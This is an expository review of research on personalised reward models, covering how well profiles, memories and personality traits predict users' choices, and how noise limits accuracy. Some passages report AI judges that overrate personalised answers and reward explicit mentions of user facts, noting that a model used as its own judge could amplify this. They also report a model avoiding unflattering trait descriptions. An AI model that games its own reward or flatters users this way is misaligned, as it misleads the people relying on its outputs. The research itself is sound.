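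Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users. But users averaged 59 queries each, so a typical model took part in only about six comparisons per user. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance alone would limit the correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one to about 0.6 for a user with 59 votes and 0.4 for one with 25. The two rating methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the individual rankings are unstable. Comparing rankings from two halves of each user's votes would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

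The study's prediction experiment is better evidence that the differences between users are real. A network predicted 18 other users' model ratings from the topics and writing style of their queries. Its error was lower than that of the average ranking, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings. This wouldn't happen if users differed only by chance. The improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the team used the same 18 users to choose the network's design.

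However, these differences may come from what people ask for rather than from their tastes. Someone who mostly asks for code may rank the models differently from someone who asks for poems because some models are better at code. A reward model already takes the prompt as input, so it doesn't need a profile to account for this.

### How much does a short profile reveal?

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, had language models read a description of a real person and predict which of two responses was that person's. GPT-4 was right 95% of the time on Reddit posts, where one response openly reflected a detail in the description, but 73% of the time on PRISM, about 63% on opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to distressing news. The team calls the problem persona sparsity, meaning that the description often contains nothing relevant to the question, just as knowing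 that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting their favourite drink.

Given the same descriptions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers was right on 63.3% of 300 survey items, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This similar accuracy suggests that the profiles lack information rather than that GPT-4 is a weak judge, although a statistical model fitted to many people's survey answers might predict better from the same details.

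On PRISM, the descriptions seem to have added almost nothing to GPT-4's accuracy. It was right on 72.7% of pairs whether it had the whole description or only the detail considered least important, so most of its accuracy must have come from judging the responses themselves. On the surveys, where neither response is better in general, it was right on 63% of pairs with the whole description and 59% with only the least important detail.

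Dong, Hu and Collier also asked the judge to state its certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's certainty was 80 or higher, it was right about 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys, compared with 70% and 60% otherwise. A developer could use a pooled score whenever the judge reports low certainty. But only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the survey items reached 80, and GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not indicate how accurate it was on the surveys.

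### Can a model infer one preference from another?

A profile may contain the relevant information indirectly. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) can connect preferences about different subjects. Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and no preference in the prompt answered the question directly. The table shows accuracy on PrefEval, an existing set of invented preferences, and on the team's own dataset, where the model was Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

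| Preferences in the prompt | PrefEval | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% |
| Five from mixed traits | 68% | 29% |
| Five that share the question's trait | 83% | 63% |
| Shared-trait preferences plus mismatched ones | 73% | 62% |

On PrefEval, preferences from mixed traits raised accuracy by 21 points, and preferences that shared a trait raised it by a further 15. Nearly all the gain on the new dataset came from the shared trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% on the new dataset with shared-trait preferences, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in finding the right preferences rather than reasoning about them.

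But the team could select those preferences only because it knew which trait each question tested. Without that information, a standard search of the user's preferences gave 30%, and a search trained to match traits gave 43%. The users were also unusually consistent, because a language model wrote each preference in the new dataset to express one trait. A real sociable person may still like to travel alone. The 83% and 63% therefore show how much knowing someone's personality would help if it shaped real preferences as consistently as it does in these data.

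Models can misread the trait itself. Gemma recognised high levels of a trait from a user's preferences every time, but recognised low levels at most 40% of the time. For example, it would often miss that someone prefers routine to novelty. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has taught models to avoid descriptions that sound unflattering.

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection between a user's past conversations and new request harder to find, because the two share almost no topics or wording. Each of its 3,504 invented users has two to four past conversations that reveal personality through stories about work. The user then describes an upsetting event, and the model has to suggest a way of coping that suits that personality, based on links psychologists have reported between personality and coping.

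Six language models chose the right coping strategy 21.5% of the time on average when given no user history. Retrieving passages from the history by shared words left accuracy at 21.5%, and retrieving them by similar meaning raised it to 22.7%. A summary of the history raised it to 24.2%, but the full history lowered it to 18.4%. Fine-tuning gave 18.0% on this task, but 84% on the benchmark's other task, judging whether a user's job matches their interests, where accuracy with no history was 50%.

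Trained classifiers could identify the user's dominant personality trait from the history more than 96% of the time, so the history did contain the clues. The fine-tuned models were also right every time the history stated the preferred strategy outright. But giving the models the user's personality raised accuracy only to 21% or 22%, because they hadn't learned which strategies go with which personalities. Training on worked reasoning that included the correct links between personalities and strategies raised accuracy by 44 points.

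A reward model would need the same links to score these answers, but it might still not predict a real person's choice, because VIBE-Bench bases the right strategy on an average tendency among people with a given personality rather than on any individual's choice.

### From real conversations to personalised answers

Invented users can also make building a profile look easier than it is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three annotators judged each step from conversation to answer, using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

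A language model extracted lasting facts about each user. Annotators then made 5,949 judgements on 1,983 of these facts, which covered 47 real users and 30 from synthetic datasets. The share of facts they found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Of the 1,225 facts they questioned, 54% generalised too far, as when the model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 16% mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

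Some of this is easy to fix. In a test on 250 facts, a small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements sent doubtful facts back for revision, and the share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

The annotators then judged which facts should influence the answer to a new request, making 11,919 judgements on nearly 4,000 pairs of a fact and a request. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while five language models selected 40% to 60%. Even the most precise model was wrong about more than 60% of the facts it selected. In one example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who likes a lively home full of people asks for a Valentine's present for a moody cat, and the model should ignore the user's taste for a lively home.

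Finally, the five models wrote personalised answers using only facts that most annotators had judged relevant. For 80 requests, the annotators compared a personalised answer with a generic one, giving a rating from 1 to 5 for each relevant fact, for a total of 1,101 ratings. A 3 meant no preference, and higher ratings favoured the personalised answer. In 54.6% of cases, the personalised answer was no better than the generic one. All five models, acting as judges, rated the personalised answers higher than people did.

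| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The reward models that the team trained on these ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3, no better than the stronger judges. The annotators' own ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other. A fourth annotator who agreed with the other three to the same extent would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average, and the best judges came fairly close to that. Their main fault was overrating personalised answers in general, which a correlation doesn't measure.

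Part of the problem was that several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, while the annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions. Across the five models, those that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90). If a developer used one model as both policy and judge, training could make it mention them even more often.

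### What users say about their own answers

The annotators in that study imagined what strangers would want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each query twice, once with nine of the person's memories and once without any. The table shows which answer people preferred under each of three instructions to the model.

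| Instruction about memories | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The team chose queries where memories substantially changed the answer, so the figures don't measure how often memory helps in everyday use. But they show that a large, well-grounded change isn't necessarily an improvement.

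On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer written with memories of the user 45% of the time. With the memories in their input, GPT-5.2 as a judge chose that answer 67% of the time and Skywork-Reward-V2 chose it 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on about 58% of the pairs and Skywork on about 53%. Always choosing the answer without memories would have matched people's choices on 55%. Skywork was more accurate when the memories were removed from its input, agreeing with people on 58.8% of the pairs.

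*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found a similar problem with personalised research reports. Four language-model judges had the same background information as the users, but predicted the users' satisfaction no better than a rule that always gives the more common verdict.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) seems to contradict this, because its language-model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. But the nine annotators were graduate students judging for somebody else, and they were asked to pick the answer that was "more personalized and useful". People and models may largely agree about which answer looks more personalised, even though the user would often prefer the other one.

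Training on users' own choices improved predictions. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares two answers on about a dozen features and learns how much weight to give each feature. It correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for people it hadn't trained on. Using only features unrelated to memory, such as length and headings, gave 67.0%, and using only the memory features gave 62.5%. The model uses the same weights for everyone, so it learned how people in general like an assistant to use memories, but not how their wishes differ.

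As in the 2024 experiments, the model was more accurate when it was more confident. Its accuracy was 83.7% on the half of the pairs where it was most confident, compared with 82.2% for the version without memory features on its own most confident half. High confidence therefore seems to occur when one answer has advantages most people notice, rather than when the user's profile is especially revealing.

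### When the request conflicts with the profile

An accurate profile can still be the wrong guide to a particular request. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (Askour and Merimi, 2026) gives the example of a customer who usually buys large, dark furniture but now wants a small bedroom to feel more spacious. The Chameleon posts suggested that people also change in less visible ways, with their psychological state varying from one occasion to another, though noise in the inferred profiles made it hard to tell how much.

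In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) used 64 rewriting tasks to build a benchmark of conflicts between a user's request and their profile. They paired each task with four preferences: one that fits the request, one that competes with its goals, one that contradicts a requirement and one that doesn't apply. For instance, a request for a notice about a workshop's new location implies that the room and time should come first, but according to the profile, the user likes such notices to start with the reason for the move.

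Three models from 2026 wrote the answers, and a fourth graded them. When the preference in the profile fitted the request, 89% of answers met the requirements and followed the preference. When it competed with the request's goals, 70% did both. When it contradicted a requirement, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the preference instead of the requirement in 10% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 1% and GPT-5.6 in none. DeepSeek, for example, turned quotations into indirect speech although the request called for the exact words.

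Following a competing preference also lowered answer quality. Gemini met the requirements and followed the preference most often, in 77% of cases, but its answers lost the most quality compared with those written without a profile. Where all three models succeeded, Gemini's answers lost 0.46 points on a five-point scale, compared with just under 0.3 for each of the others. A reward model that checked only requirements and preferences would rank Gemini first and miss this loss. The benchmark's designers decided that explicit requirements take priority, and no users judged the answers, so the results don't show how much users would mind.

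Changing preferences limit a reward model's accuracy only when the input doesn't reveal the change. If someone who usually likes casual prose asks for a formal letter, the model can score formal drafts higher. But if someone wants a shorter answer than usual because they're about to board a train, and doesn't mention it, even a complete record of their past choices will lead the model to score a longer answer too highly.

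### How consistent are people's own choices?

The remaining limit on prediction is noise in people's own choices. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, with a rate of 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

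These rates aren't themselves the highest accuracy a model could reach, because noise affects both choices. If a person picks the answer they really prefer with probability p each time, two independent choices agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If each choice has an 80% chance of matching the person's real preference, two choices on the same pair will agree 68% of the time, and a model that always knew the real preference would match 80% of the choices. That assumes every choice is equally reliable. If some are certain and the rest are coin flips, 68% agreement means that even this model would match only 68%. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80% for all pairs, and between 74% and 85% for strong preferences. The team presents its model's 72.8% as close to the 74% consistency rate, but there could be as much as 12 points left to gain.

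The 68% comes from 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. Switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons in those three days, which a repeat test can't distinguish from noise. Even so, the figures suggest more noise than is implied by the 2025 comparison of eight personalisation methods, which put the limit on consistency at about 90%.

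Noise in the test data also makes a reward model look worse than it is. If 20% of choices go against the person's real preference, a model that identifies the real preference 75% of the time will score 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants chose between chatbot answers and then explained their decisions. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice in 91% of cases. This suggests that many of the choices weren't firmly held, though it doesn't measure how noisy they were, because participants might still have made the same choices again.

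Noise in the training data does less harm when there are many choices to learn from. Wu randomly reversed a share of the labels in a large preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. Random reversals bring the win rates closer to 50% but don't change which answer wins more often. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, it still wins 62% of the time after 30% of the labels are reversed (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The model still learns to score that answer higher, but the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49.

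A model fitted to one person can't rely on this averaging. If four of a user's 20 choices go against their real preferences, those four may be the only evidence about some of their tastes. The mistakes are also likely to fall on pairs with similar scores, where they do the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all of the signal, but they kept most of it when the 30% with the largest gaps were reversed.
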